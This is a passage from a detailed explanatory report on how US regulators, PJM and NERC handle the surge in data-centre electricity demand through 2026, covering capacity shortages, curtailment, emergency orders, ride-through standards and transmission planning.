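The consultants also argued that grid operators are neither independent nor disinterested. Transmission owners earn a regulated return on new lines, and owners of power plants earn more when supply is tight. Both groups belong to the organisations that FERC asked to write the rules, and PJM's transmission owners wrote their own cost proposals. The proposals may still be fair, and FERC can reject them, but the commissioners will be judging drafts written by companies with money at stake. Under Wright's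 national rule, FERC would have done the drafting itself but faced a fight over jurisdiction.

It is hard to tell whether issuing orders instead of a national rule has saved time. FERC issued the orders eight months after Wright's letter, the operators took five more months to respond, and the public will still comment on their proposals. A national rule might have taken longer, especially if states had sued.

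Makholm and Olive expect some data centres to avoid the queue by generating their own power with natural gas from interstate pipelines. They expect others to choose states without a grid operator, where utilities plan plants and lines together and can keep a data centre's costs separate from those of other customers. FERC's orders do not cover those states, although Linklaters' *FERC Orders Data Center Integration Reforms* (2026) notes that the commission has not ruled out further action there.

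## The PJM shortage: who decides which customers lose power

Connecting data centres faster does not add the generating capacity they need. PJM, which serves 67 million people, expects that from June 2027 it will have less capacity than its reliability standard requires, and its independent market monitor blames data centres for almost all of the gap. In August 2026 PJM proposed rules under which new data centres without their own supply would lose power before other customers. FERC rejected most of that plan on 9 October, mainly because PJM would have been making decisions about retail customers that are reserved for the states.

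### How PJM buys capacity

PJM owns no power plants. It pays plant owners for the electricity they produce and, separately, for a promise to be available when demand is highest. PJM buys this promise, called capacity, in an auction for each delivery year, which runs from June to May.

PJM's planners forecast the year's peak demand and add a margin for breakdowns and extreme weather. They discount each plant's size according to how likely it is to run when the grid is short of power, so a solar farm adds little capacity on a winter night. PJM accepts the cheapest offers first, and every accepted plant earns the price of the most expensive offer PJM needed. Utilities and retail suppliers pay for the capacity and pass the cost on to their customers.

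The table shows how the price has changed. The auction results come from The Energy News Beat's newsletter *Who Pays for the Data Center's Power Plant?* (2026), which draws on PJM's auction report. The last column is a Dow Jones simulation of the same auctions without PJM's price cap, reported in Gayed's *FERC Told PJM You Cannot Curtail Your Way Out of a Shortage* (2026).

| Delivery year | Auction price ($ per MW-day) | Simulated price without the cap ($ per MW-day) |
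|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | 28.92 | – |
| 2025/26 | 269.92 | – |
| 2026/27 | 329.17 | 388.57 |
| 2027/28 | 333.44 | 529.80 |
| 2028/29 | 325.00 | 554.72 |

Capacity for a 300 MW data centre cost about $3 million a year at the 2024/25 price and will cost about $36 million at the 2028/29 price. Other customers pay the higher price too, and the total annual cost rose from $2.2 billion to $16.4 billion. New Jersey's utility board said in June 2025 that capacity prices were the main driver of increases of about $23 to $28 in monthly household bills. Data centres do not explain all of the first jump, because PJM had also begun to give many existing plants less credit.

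The December 2025 auction fell about 6,600 MW short of PJM's requirement for 2027/28, according to Certrec, a compliance consultancy. The July 2026 auction fell 6,831 MW short for 2028/29, even though the price reached the cap. PJM had wanted a reserve margin of 20% and got 14.4%. The smaller margin raises the odds that a heatwave or several breakdowns at once will leave the region without enough power, though it does not make blackouts certain.

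### Why supply fell behind

PJM's market monitor, a private firm that checks PJM's markets for abuse, wrote in November 2025 that the tight supply was "almost entirely the result of large data center load additions", according to Maize in *DOE data center fast track plan draws fire*. It counted both connected and forecast data centres. About 15 GW of generation has also closed since 2022, and PJM expects roughly 70 GW of new large load by 2038.

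Power plants usually take longer to build than data centres, and PJM's auctions add to the difficulty by buying capacity for one year at a time. The auction for the year starting in June 2027 was held only 18 months ahead, so a winning developer would have had little time to build and only one year of guaranteed income. Just 317 MW of new generation and 208 MW of upgrades to existing plants cleared the July 2026 auction.

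Gayed blames the price cap. He calculates that it deprived a new plant of about $84,000 per MW a year in the latest auction, which he thinks is enough to keep investors away. But without the cap, the same auction might have cost customers nearly $30 billion instead of $16.4 billion, and most of the extra money would have gone to existing plants. Few developers could have built a new plant between July 2026 and June 2028 at any price.

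Longer contracts may matter more. On 6 October 2026 Google agreed to buy 890 MW of additional output from 11 Constellation reactors for 20 years. Constellation will invest more than $4.3 billion in the upgrades and expects the first added output by 2028 and all of it by the end of 2032. According to Gayed, capacity payments at the capped price would take about 41 years to repay that investment.

### The January 2026 push for an emergency auction

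The White House also chose long contracts. On 16 January 2026 Energy Secretary Chris Wright and Interior Secretary Doug Burgum, who lead the National Energy Dominance Council, joined the governors of all 13 PJM states in a statement of principles. They urged PJM to hold an emergency auction by September that would guarantee new power plants 15 years of revenue, and they wanted data centres to pay the full cost. They also asked PJM to extend its price cap for existing plants.

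Analysts at the bank Jefferies estimated that the auction could support about $15 billion of new plants with up to 7.5 GW of capacity, according to Energy Connects' *Trump Pushes for Emergency Power Auction to Support AI Boom* (2026). The statement was not binding, and Burgum called it "essentially guidance". The officials had not invited PJM to the event. The governors had some leverage because Pennsylvania's Josh Shapiro had threatened to take his state out of PJM if costs kept rising.

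PJM's board announced its own plan for a backstop purchase within hours. It kept a price cap in the July auction, but the emergency auction took longer to design. PJM first asked its members, who include utilities, plant owners and large customers, to agree on a design. Only one proposal won a supermajority, and the board rejected it because it might not have secured enough capacity to cover the shortfall, according to National Law Review's *PJM’s Proposal to FERC Targets Data Centers and Other Large Load Customers* (2026). On 27 July the board announced its own design, which PJM filed with FERC four days later.

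In its July reply to FERC's question about supply, PJM (2026) cited the backstop and a framework for serving large loads when capacity runs short.

The White House and governors had set September as the deadline, and PJM planned to accept offers from 30 September. On 29 September FERC accepted the proposal but suspended it for five months, according to National Law Review's *FERC Suspends PJM’s Reliability Backstop Auction* (2026). FERC approved contracts of up to 15 years and an average price of no more than $555 per MW-day. It was not satisfied with the collateral that electricity suppliers would post, the rules for transmission owners that leave PJM, or the way PJM would divide the cost. FERC's chair, Laura Swett, called the situation a "mess" (Howland, 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*).

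PJM had proposed to charge each utility's zone according to its near-term growth in demand. Suppliers in the zone would share the charge in proportion to their load. FERC worried that the measure of growth would miss data centres that utilities had already included in their ordinary forecasts. A zone with many such data centres would then pay too little, and households elsewhere would have to make up the difference.

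DOE had pressed for a September auction but sided with FERC on the cost rules. On 7 October it filed a statement urging PJM to protect existing customers from the cost of serving data centres, and cited the companies' voluntary pledge on bills. The filing appears to be DOE's first of this kind at FERC in at least five years, according to Howland (2026), in *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*.

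PJM filed a revised plan on 29 October that would divide costs according to the growth in large loads between the summer peak of 2026 and the forecast for 2028/29. FERC had suggested that an exemption for some city-owned utilities and cooperatives might be unfair to others, and the revised plan drops it. The bidding window would open on 1 March 2027, and PJM (2026) expects to post results on 10 May.

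Even if PJM meets those dates, the winning plants need not operate until June 2032, five years after PJM expects the shortage to begin. PJM also charges suppliers, not data centres, so state commissions will decide how much of the cost reaches households. PJM acknowledged in August that its plan depends on states protecting their retail customers (Howland, 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*).

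Nobody yet knows how much PJM will buy. Utilities have since lowered their forecasts for large loads, and Jefferies analysts think the target could fall from about 6,800 MW to as little as 630 MW, according to *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026). At the maximum average price, the larger purchase would cost about $1.4 billion a year and the smaller one about $130 million. If the new forecasts are right, much of the shortfall came from data centres that will open later than expected or never, but if they are too low, PJM will buy too little. PJM gets these forecasts from the utilities, which rely on what developers tell them.

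### The plan to cut new data centres first

The market monitor had suggested that PJM refuse to connect large data centres it could not serve reliably, and asked FERC to declare that PJM already had the authority to do so. FERC rejected the complaint in March 2026. New York's reliability council, NYSRC (2026), quotes the commissioners as saying that the complaint failed on procedure and that the monitor had raised "very important issues". RTO Insider, a trade publication, reported that the commissioners were considering the same issues in other cases.

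PJM therefore looked for a way to connect data centres without promising them power at all times. The plan it filed on 13 August 2026 gave two options to new customers of 50 MW or more that connected without enough capacity of their own by 1 June 2027. They could sign up new supply, under rules called Bring Your Own New Capacity, or accept the Interim Resource Adequacy Service and be among the first to lose power in a shortage.

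Utilities would have cut power to these data centres before PJM called on demand response from other customers. The data centres would have received some compensation for each cut unless they waived it. From the 2029/30 auction, PJM would also have stopped buying capacity for them, so they would no longer have raised capacity prices for other customers. Existing data centres would have kept their normal service.

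PJM told Reuters that it has no authority to disconnect individual sites and would rely on utilities and state governments to make the cuts, according to Tom's Hardware's *America's largest grid wants to cut power to new data centers first*.

### Why FERC rejected it

FERC's main objection was that most data centres are retail customers, a point the states had also raised against Wright's proposal on connections. PJM's rules appeared to place obligations directly on these customers and to "dictate which retail customers taking retail service will be curtailed". FERC also thought the compensation looked like a retail rate, since it would in effect change what a customer paid for its service. T&D World's *Largest US Grid Operator PJM Triggers ‘Maximum Gen Alert’* quotes these findings.

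The commissioners added that the plan appeared to discriminate against large loads. The Federal Power Act forbids undue discrimination, which generally means treating similar customers differently without a good reason. Under PJM's plan, a new 50 MW data centre would have lost power before an existing one of the same size next door, and before a new 49 MW one.

PJM had a reason for the distinction, because new customers that arrive without their own supply add to an existing shortage. But an older data centre draws on the same supply, and in most places cutting either one by the same amount would give the grid the same relief.

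FERC has allowed PJM to offer interruptible service in other circumstances. In the co-location case, the services were forms of transmission service that customers could choose, and PJM's November filing would open them to other large loads. A new curtailment plan might also have a better chance of approval if it made utilities, which buy capacity through PJM, responsible for the cuts and let them and the states decide which customers lose power. PJM may file again, but FERC has not said that it would accept such a plan.

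Two parts of the August plan survived. FERC accepted the definition of a large load as 50 MW or more at one site and the Large Load Registry, which took effect on 12 October. Utilities must report each large customer's location, capacity supply and schedule for increasing demand. PJM wants to share the data with states so that they can set priorities for cutting power, but the registry gives neither PJM nor the states new authority to act on it.

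David Rosner, a FERC commissioner, said that data centres not serving critical functions should lose power before ordinary customers in an emergency. He said the states would have to make that rule, and asked their regulators for "clear rules for which customers should be curtailed first", according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*. He also thought utilities should cut data centres only after voluntary demand response had run out, whereas PJM had wanted to cut them before using it.

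Rosner's exception for critical functions would be hard to apply. One building may both store a hospital's records and train an AI model, and a site's location and size do not show which servers do what. PJM's thirteen states and the District of Columbia could also write different rules for the same shortage.

### One hour of shortage

In a hypothetical shortage on a hot weekday in July 2028, demand would peak at about 6 p.m. The day before, PJM's forecasters would see that the available plants might not be enough. PJM would then issue a Maximum Generation Alert, telling plant and transmission owners to postpone maintenance and warning neighbouring grids that it may cut exports. PJM issued one on 12 October 2026, when unusually warm weather coincided with planned outages.

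By mid-afternoon every available plant is running, and PJM still expects to be 5,000 MW short at the peak. It calls on demand response from factories, shops and some data centres. Suppose they provide 4,000 MW.

PJM must cover the remaining 1,000 MW within minutes, or the whole grid may become unstable. If the Energy Secretary has issued an emergency order, PJM may be able to have large customers switch from the grid to their backup generators. If that is not enough, PJM declares the highest level of energy emergency and orders each utility to cut a set amount of power by disconnecting customers. PJM does not choose which homes or businesses lose power.

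A utility responsible for a tenth of a 1,000 MW cut must cut 100 MW. Its operators choose from a prepared list of local circuits, which normally excludes those serving hospitals, police stations and other essential users. On a hot evening, 100 MW might be the demand of about 30,000 homes. The utility rotates the outage among neighbourhoods so that no one is without power for too long.

A 300 MW data centre in the same area could provide the whole amount by cutting its use by a third. But it probably has its own high-voltage connection, so switching off neighbourhood circuits would not affect it. The utility would have to instruct it separately, and whether the utility may do so depends on state rules, the rate the state commission approved and the customer's contract. Since 2025, Texas, which is outside PJM's region, has required new large loads to be able to cut their use in an emergency.

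Under PJM's rejected plan, the utilities would have cut the new data centres first. If those sites had been using 2,000 MW at the peak, demand response would have covered the rest and no household would have lost power. Under the current rules, who loses power depends on what each state has decided before that afternoon. If a state has no rule for data centres, the utility's operators follow the existing list.

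### The Energy Secretary's emergency power

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act gives the Energy Secretary an emergency authority that neither FERC nor PJM has. If the Secretary finds that a sudden rise in demand or a shortage of electricity, fuel or plants has caused an emergency, he can order companies to generate, deliver or exchange electricity. Orders that conflict with environmental law expire after 90 days, but he can renew them. For decades the department used this authority rarely, mostly when utilities or grid operators asked it to during storms and heatwaves.

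Since May 2025 Wright has also used it to stop power plants from closing. His first order kept open the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan, which was due to close eight days later. The 1,420 MW plant is in the territory of the Midcontinent grid operator, MISO. Both MISO and Michigan's regulators had approved the closure. A week later Wright issued a similar order for two units at the Eddystone plant in Pennsylvania, with PJM's support. By the end of 2025 he had issued others for plants in Washington State, Indiana and Colorado.

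Keeping Campbell open had cost $259 million by 30 June 2026, after subtracting the $239 million that the plant earned in MISO's market. That is about $650,000 a day. FERC spread the cost among customers across MISO's northern and central region.

Michigan, Illinois, Minnesota and environmental groups went to court, and on 11 September 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington vacated the first Campbell order, according to The Vanguard USA's *DOE Orders Campbell Coal Plant Kept Available Into 2027* (2026). The judges held that there had been no emergency of the kind the statute requires and that DOE could not use section 202(c) to keep the plant running past its retirement date. They called the section a "limited backstop mechanism" and warned that DOE's broad reading of "emergency" invited frequent federal intervention.

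The ruling came more than a year after the order expired, and Wright had renewed it several times by then. On 14 November he issued another, which keeps the plant available until 12 February 2027. DOE said the emergency persisted, citing a federal report on the previous winter's Arctic cold. Its announcement did not mention the court's decision. The department could still appeal to the Supreme Court. Opponents may have to challenge each new order, and each may expire before a court can rule on it.

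Wright's supporters can argue that a region short of capacity should not lose a working plant, because an existing plant is more useful over the winter than one due in 2032. The court objected that a possible shortage months or years away is a planning problem, which Congress left to the states and grid operators.

The orders for the Wagner plant in Maryland are closer to the traditional use of the emergency authority. An agreement with the state's environment department limits one 397 MW unit there to 438 hours a year on fuel oil, or 5% of the time. PJM had to run the unit so often in 2026 that by August it estimated no hours were left. PJM tried to get the limit changed, but the state and the EPA's regional office said that would take a long time. Wright has issued three orders letting the unit exceed its limit, the latest covering 18 November to 31 December, according to The Vanguard USA's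 *DOE Renews Emergency Order for Wagner Unit 4 Through Dec. 31* (2026). PJM may use the extra hours only during or shortly before an emergency, or when it runs the unit under a settlement that FERC has accepted.

Wright has also used section 202(c) to give PJM access to the generators that data centres keep for blackouts. In May 2026, during a heatwave in which PJM expected less than 5,800 MW of reserves, an order let it call on large customers with backup generation as a last resort before rolling blackouts. Tom's Hardware wrote that data centres were curtailed under the order, but it gave no amounts. A second order, covering 13 to 16 October, let PJM use backup generators before declaring the highest level of emergency. DOE estimates that the country has more than 35 GW of unused backup generation.

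The October order took effect four days after FERC had told PJM that it could not decide which retail customers to cut. A data centre that switches to its own generators relieves the grid by as much as one that loses power, but its servers keep running. Congress gave Wright an emergency power that FERC lacks, so he could authorise for a few days something close to what PJM had wanted as a permanent rule. Most backup generators burn diesel, and their air permits usually limit how long they can run. The appeals court's ruling on Campbell concerned a plant due to retire, so it did not settle how much authority the Secretary has over generators that belong to a utility's customers.

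## Data centres that disconnect suddenly: who sets reliability rules

During the October 2026 emergency, PJM could call on data centres to switch to their own generators and relieve the grid. Data centres also switch automatically when a brief dip in voltage triggers their protective equipment. If many do this together, the grid loses a very large load within seconds. On 22 July 2026, data centres in northern Virginia cut their demand on the grid by about 3,800 MW in this way. No federal standard required them to stay connected, because NERC's reliability standards did not apply to data centres.

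### Why a sudden loss of load disturbs the grid

Sudden disconnections usually start with a fault, such as a short circuit on a power line. Current rushes towards the fault, and the voltage falls across the surrounding area. Protective equipment disconnects the line, normally in less than a tenth of a second, and the voltage recovers. Because many faults are temporary, the equipment then automatically reconnects the line. If the fault is still there, the voltage dips again.

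When the voltage dips, most customers notice at worst a flicker, but a data centre's uninterruptible power supply takes over immediately to keep the servers running. How the servers return to grid power depends on the equipment, according to NERC's *Incident Review*. Battery systems usually reconnect them as soon as the voltage recovers. Other systems use a flywheel to supply power while a diesel engine starts, and staff typically have to switch these back by hand. Some data centres also have a control that counts dips and, after a set number, typically three within a minute, moves the site to backup power until someone reconnects it.

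When the data centres disconnect, power plants are still producing electricity for them. The turbines receive as much steam, gas or water as before but have less load to drive, so they speed up. This raises the grid's frequency, which depends on their speed, above its normal 60 hertz (Hz, or cycles per second) until plants cut their output.

Voltage rises for a different reason. Heavy current lowers the voltage along a line, so utilities raise it with devices such as capacitor banks. When the data centres disconnect, less current flows and the voltage falls less along the line, but the capacitors are still connected. The voltage stays too high until operators switch the capacitors off or lower it with other equipment.

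The whole eastern grid shares one frequency, and its size limits how much that frequency rises when data centres disconnect suddenly. Voltage rises mainly near the data centres, where it can damage equipment or cause more sites to disconnect.

### The events of July 2024 and July 2026

At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a device that protects a 230-kilovolt line from lightning failed and caused a permanent fault. The line's automatic controls kept trying to restore it, which produced six faults in 82 seconds. Each fault lasted 42 to 66 milliseconds, and the voltage nearby fell to 25% to 40% of normal. The utility's equipment cleared every fault correctly.

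NERC found that customers' own equipment had disconnected about 1,500 MW of load, all of it at data centres. Roughly 1,260 MW disconnected at the third voltage dip, 16 seconds after the first, and stayed off for hours. NERC attributed most of the loss to the controls that count dips. Frequency peaked at 60.047 Hz, and voltage reached 107% of normal before operators removed capacitor banks. Neither was dangerous that evening, but grid planners had traditionally prepared for the sudden loss of power plants and had not expected to lose so much demand at once.

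A similar loss of about 1,500 MW occurred in the same area, the territory of the utility Dominion, on 17 February 2025. The loss on 22 July 2026 was two and a half times as large. At 7:56 a.m. a mechanical failure took a 230-kilovolt line in northern Virginia out of service. Data centres dropped 2,970 MW, the voltage rose, and the high voltage caused other data centres to drop a further 1,099 MW, according to Dominion's preliminary findings, which PJM published in August. PJM's total load fell from 99,984 MW to 96,205 MW, a net loss of about 3,800 MW. *Massive disconnect of power roiled largest US electric grid* (McLaughlin, 2026) reported that sensors recorded voltage disturbances as far away as Chicago.

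PJM's operators ordered power plants to reduce output and used other equipment to lower the voltage. They brought supply and demand back within limits in nine minutes, compared with the 30 that NERC allows. In August PJM said the loss had not significantly affected the grid's reliability. By November, when it was asking FERC for new rules, PJM (2026) described such events as serious threats to reliability and safety. Both can be true because the operators handled this loss but might not handle a much larger one. PJM already serves around 10 GW of large computing loads, and the July loss equalled more than a third of that.

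It is hard to say who was at fault in July. Dominion's equipment isolated the failed line and the data centres protected their servers, both as designed. PJM had to deal with the result but had no rule limiting how sensitive a customer's equipment could be.

### Section 215 and NERC's register

The federal power to make such a rule comes from section 215 of the Federal Power Act. Congress added it in 2005, two years after a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Until then, the industry's reliability rules had been voluntary. Under section 215, FERC certifies one organisation to write mandatory standards, and it chose NERC in 2006.

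NERC drafts a standard and puts it to a ballot of industry participants. If the standard passes and NERC's board adopts it, FERC decides whether to approve it. Once it is approved, NERC can enforce it with fines under FERC's supervision, and FERC can also enforce it directly. FERC can order NERC to submit a standard on a particular subject by a deadline, but it cannot write the text itself and must send any standard it rejects back to NERC.

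The section covers all "users, owners and operators" of the bulk-power system, meaning the high-voltage network and the power plants that keep it stable. It does not distinguish between wholesale and retail customers, so it largely avoids the dispute over whether connecting a data centre is a federal or state matter. It applies even in Texas. States may add their own reliability rules if these do not conflict with a federal standard.

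In practice, a company has to comply only if it is on NERC's register, which lists companies by what they do, such as owning power plants, running transmission lines or balancing supply and demand. The register had no category for customers that only use electricity. This made sense when customers were small compared with the grid and rarely disconnected together. One steel mill might stop suddenly, but dozens would not stop in the same second because of the same dip in voltage. Data centres do, partly because companies have copied similar designs from site to site, as Shalin Savalia wrote in POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (2026). Savalia was giving a personal view and is an engineer at Amazon Web Services, a large data-centre operator.

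### NERC's work since 2024

NERC set up a Large Loads Task Force in August 2024, a month after the first big event. Its review of that event, published in January 2025, left open the question "Should large loads be a NERC registered entity?" In September 2025, NERC issued a Level 2 alert, which recommends action to companies already on its register. According to NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan* (2026), the replies showed that many companies had no process for coordinating the protective settings of large loads, and many were waiting for another body, usually their grid operator, to act.

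On 4 May 2026 NERC went further with a Level 3 alert, its most serious type. Large losses and swings in demand were happening within seconds, leaving operators little or no time to respond. The alert set out seven "essential actions" on matters such as computer models of data centres, recording equipment and tests before a site opens. Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026) explains that the actions were not mandatory and that companies faced no penalty for ignoring them. Companies did have to answer 33 questions by 3 August. The alert went only to registered companies, so a utility could ask a data centre for its settings, but NERC could not require the data centre to answer.

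On 1 April, NERC proposed a new category, the Computational Load Entity, to apply its rules directly to data centres. The category would have covered sites with at least 20 MW of connected load, at least 1 MW of computing load, and a connection at 60 kilovolts or more, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NERC Signals Rare Level 3 Alert on Large Loads and Data Centers* (2026).

On 16 July FERC made NERC's voluntary timetable mandatory. FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) requires NERC to file its first standards by 31 December and a plan for a second set by 1 March 2027. FERC also expected new registration rules by 31 December. The largest loss in PJM's history came six days after the order.

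On 19 August, NERC revised its proposal, splitting the new category into owners and operators of computing loads and raising both thresholds, according to Ampyx Cyber's *NERC Computational Load Registration* (2026). The split matters where one company owns the building and another runs the equipment inside. The standards that passed the final ballot in October apply to computing loads of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kilovolts or more (Walton, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*, 2026). A 30 MW data centre would have had to register under the April proposal but not under these thresholds. The higher thresholds spare smaller companies the cost of compliance, but a cluster of 30 MW sites could still disconnect at the same time.

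NERC sent its proposal to FERC in November, according to *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026). Even quick approval will not by itself prevent another disconnection like the one in July. PJM's engineers say the first set of standards does not include "ride-through" requirements, which would require a data centre to stay connected during a disturbance of a given depth and length. NERC expects to add those in 2027, three years after the first event.

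### What PJM proposed in November

On 16 November, the day it filed its plan to speed up connections, PJM asked FERC to approve ride-through requirements for computing loads of 50 MW or more, without waiting for NERC. The requirements would take effect on 16 January 2027. New data centres would have to meet them before connecting. Existing ones would have a year from the effective date or from the start of commercial operation, whichever is later.

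The technical limits are set out in PJM's *Draft of Ride Through Tariff and Manual Revisions for Large Computational Loads* (2026), which PJM circulated in September and described as subject to revision. The draft applied to connections at 100 kilovolts or more and gave the minimum time that a data centre must stay connected at each voltage:

| Voltage, as a share of normal | Minimum time connected |
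|---|---|
| Above 120% | None |
| Above 110%, up to 120% | 1 second |
| 90% to 110% | No limit; must stay connected |
| 80% to below 90% | 2 seconds |
| 50% to below 80% | 0.5 seconds |
| Below 50% | 0.25 seconds |

When voltage was between 50% and 90% of normal, a data centre could reduce its consumption only in proportion to the fall in voltage. Below 50%, it could cut as much as it needed to. In both cases it would have to return to at least 90% of its earlier consumption within two seconds after the voltage recovered, unless studies showed that a slower return was safer. The draft also prohibited controls that switch a site to backup power solely because a certain number of voltage dips have occurred. If the equipment could not work without such a control, the site would have to withstand at least six dips in 90 seconds.

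These limits would have covered the 2024 event. The longest dip lasted 66 milliseconds, well under the quarter of a second allowed for such a low voltage, and the six dips came within 82 seconds. A battery system that took over during each dip and then returned the servers to the grid would have complied, but a flywheel system that stayed on diesel until a technician arrived would not have. PJM says its proposal would also have reduced the impact of the July 2026 event.

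Some owners will have to do more than change settings to comply. Savalia wrote that riding through a disturbance lets it reach further into the building than current designs permit, and that some changes need new firmware or take years. Some existing equipment cannot ride through at all. A one-year deadline may therefore be hard to meet, and PJM said in its draft that it was exploring extensions. But exempting sites that are already connected would do little about the present risk, because those sites caused the 2024 and 2026 losses.

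### Federal standards, state rules and utility contracts

Texas has taken the opposite approach to existing sites. Its ride-through rules exempt, among others, data centres that were operating or had approval to start by 14 November 2025, according to *PJM LCL Ride-through Requirements* (Egan and Choi, 2026), a presentation by two PJM engineers. The state's utility commission approved the rules on 9 July 2026, and they took effect on 1 August, before any federal standard was ready. Texas could move quickly because one state commission oversees one grid operator. In PJM's region, every state would have to pass compatible rules. Virginia could deal with much of the current problem alone, but it has no authority over a cluster of data centres in Ohio, whose disconnection would affect the same grid.

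A utility can act sooner than either by writing requirements into its connection terms, and it knows how its own lines behave after a fault. Dominion requires large computing loads to withstand at least six automatic attempts to restore a line, each lasting 50 to 70 milliseconds, which closely matches what happened in 2024. American Electric Power (AEP), another utility in PJM's region, requires large customers to withstand at least two consecutive voltage excursions. A data centre that disconnects at the third dip could meet AEP's minimum and still leave the grid just as most of the load did in 2024. Utilities may also struggle to change existing contracts, and a utility that wants a customer's business has some reason not to ask for too much. Most of the harm from a lenient contract may fall on customers of other utilities.

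PJM's proposal combines these approaches. PJM would set a regional minimum, and transmission owners could add stricter requirements where their lines needed them. The September draft made the utility or other supplier that buys transmission service responsible for ensuring that the data centre complied. This may help with the objection about retail customers that defeated PJM's curtailment plan in October. But under the draft, each large computing load also "shall satisfy" the requirements, which a data-centre company could challenge on the same ground. PJM can answer that FERC raised ride-through in its June order and that the rule protects the transmission system without deciding who goes without power.

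A NERC standard would have a firmer legal basis and apply nationwide, with fines for violations, but drafting, balloting and federal approval can take years. Wind and solar plants went through a similar process when their electronics began disconnecting during minor disturbances. PJM and its members approved voluntary guidelines for them in 2019, and mandatory federal standards came later.

Savalia argues that data-centre companies should not wait for any of these rules. Texas planners are told to assume that a site with uncertain settings will disconnect if the voltage falls below 75% of normal for 20 milliseconds, and will stay disconnected for the rest of the study. A company that documents better performance can have its site studied on that basis, which gives it a reason to test its equipment and share the results. Savalia also wants utilities to publish how their lines reconnect after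 a fault, because companies need that information to match their data centres' settings to the reconnection sequence.

All these rules deal mainly with data centres disconnecting. Reconnecting can also disturb the grid, because 1,500 MW of demand returning at once would need an equally sudden increase in generation. NERC warned about this in its first review and urged operators to agree on how quickly large customers may reconnect. PJM plans to develop limits in the first quarter of 2027. Until then, how quickly a data centre reconnects depends on what each utility has arranged with its customers.

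## Long-distance power lines: who plans and who approves them

If data centres need more power than nearby plants can supply, new lines must bring it from further away, and a line that crosses several states can take longer to approve than to build. Utilities and grid operators plan new lines region by region under FERC's rules, and no federal body plans a national grid. Each state decides whether a line may cross its land. DOE studies where the country is short of lines, can designate national corridors, and lends money to builders.

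The federal government owns some lines itself. Two agencies within DOE carry power from federal dams across much of the West, and the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal corporation, runs the grid in its own area. But each plans only for its own network. Most of the country's lines date from the 1960s and 1970s and are reaching the end of their useful life, according to a federal study covered in *Missouri power grid faces costly upgrades* (Schleis, 2026). Companies will have to replace many of them whether or not data centres arrive.

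### How regions plan

Congress made coordination between utilities voluntary in 1935. Section 202(a) of the Federal Power Act directs FERC to organise regional districts for this coordination, and today's grid operators grew out of the provision (Benesch, *D.C. Circuit Rejects DOE’s Use Of Emergency Authority*, 2026). Section 202(b) lets FERC order one company to connect with another's facilities only if a state commission or a power company applies. Neither provision lets FERC decide that the country needs a line from Kansas to Indiana and order someone to build it.

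FERC regulates how regions plan power lines. Its Order No. 1000, issued in 2011, required utilities to take part in regional planning and agree on how to share the cost of the lines they selected. The order also let other companies compete to build regional lines by ending a federal right of first refusal, which had allowed the local utility to claim any such line in its territory.

A line planned for southern Wisconsin shows how many steps the process takes. In December 2024 the board of the grid operator MISO approved a group of high-voltage lines, including one that would run about 190 miles across Wisconsin at 765 kilovolts. MISO estimates the group's benefits at 1.8 to 3.5 times its cost. In 2026, after a competition, MISO chose Midcontinent Grid Solutions to develop the Wisconsin line. The company plans to apply for state approval in early 2027, according to its announcement, *Public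 Input Begins for New Power Line to Reinforce Wisconsin Electric Grid* (2026), which would be more than two years after MISO's decision. It does not yet know where the line will cross the state border, because another utility is developing the Illinois part.

Midwestern utilities want FERC to restore their right of first refusal, arguing that less competition would get lines built faster (Schleis 2026, *Midwest utilities want less competition to build the grid faster*). Restoring it would remove the bidding stage, which took MISO more than a year in this case, but it would also remove a check on cost. The local utility would still need the state's approval.

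Even a grid operator may not control its own planning. PJM's transmission owners proposed letting PJM make planning decisions without its members committee's approval. FERC rejected the proposal, and in June 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the rejection (Dreid 2026, *DC Circ. Backs FERC Rejection Of Grid-Planning Deal*).

### Order No. 1920

FERC issued a broader planning rule, Order No. 1920, in May 2024. Its staff had found that regions were expanding their grids piecemeal to meet needs only a few years away. The order requires grid operators and utilities to plan 20 years ahead and redo the plan at least every five years. They must consider state laws, likely plant closures, fuel costs and requests for new connections, and they must assess each proposed line for seven kinds of benefit, such as lower operating costs and fewer outages in extreme weather. They must also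 publish their criteria for choosing lines. The order does not require them to choose any, and it does not set up joint nationwide planning.

The commissioners approved the rule two to one. Mark Christie, who later opposed Wright's proposal on connections, dissented, calling the rule "a pretext to enact a sweeping policy agenda that Congress never passed," according to NJ Spotlight News' *FERC makes long-awaited move to overhaul the electric grid* (2024). He objected that customers in one state could end up paying for a neighbour's renewable-energy policy, and that states could not refuse the planning criteria. The objection about who pays now applies to data centres too, because a line that serves data centres in Virginia can raise bills in Maryland.

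FERC gave the states a larger role in two later orders. When grid operators and utilities file their plans for complying with the rule, they must now include any cost-sharing method the states agree on, as Troutman Energy Report explained. Christie, by then FERC's chair, was among the four commissioners who approved the second order in April 2025.

Order No. 1920 remains in force, but some states, transmission companies and consumer advocates are challenging it in the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court in Richmond, Virginia. FERC lists all three orders in the same case. Another group of states supports FERC in the Massachusetts Attorney General's *Brief of Amici Curiae States in Support of Respondent* (2026). The judges heard the case on 15 September 2026 and appeared inclined to uphold the order, according to *4th Circ. Probes Party Standing Over FERC Grid Planning Rule* (Setty, 2026).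 They spent much of the hearing on whether the challengers had the right to sue. Their ruling was still pending that autumn. If they uphold the order, regions will have to plan further ahead, but a 20-year plan will do little to help a company that wants power within three years.

### A state's refusal

States decide the routes of the lines in a regional plan. In May 2026 the Kansas Corporation Commission, which regulates the state's utilities, considered a 133-mile line that the utility Evergy wanted to build from south-central Kansas to Delaware, Oklahoma. SPP had included the line in its regional plan and expected it to be running by 2029.

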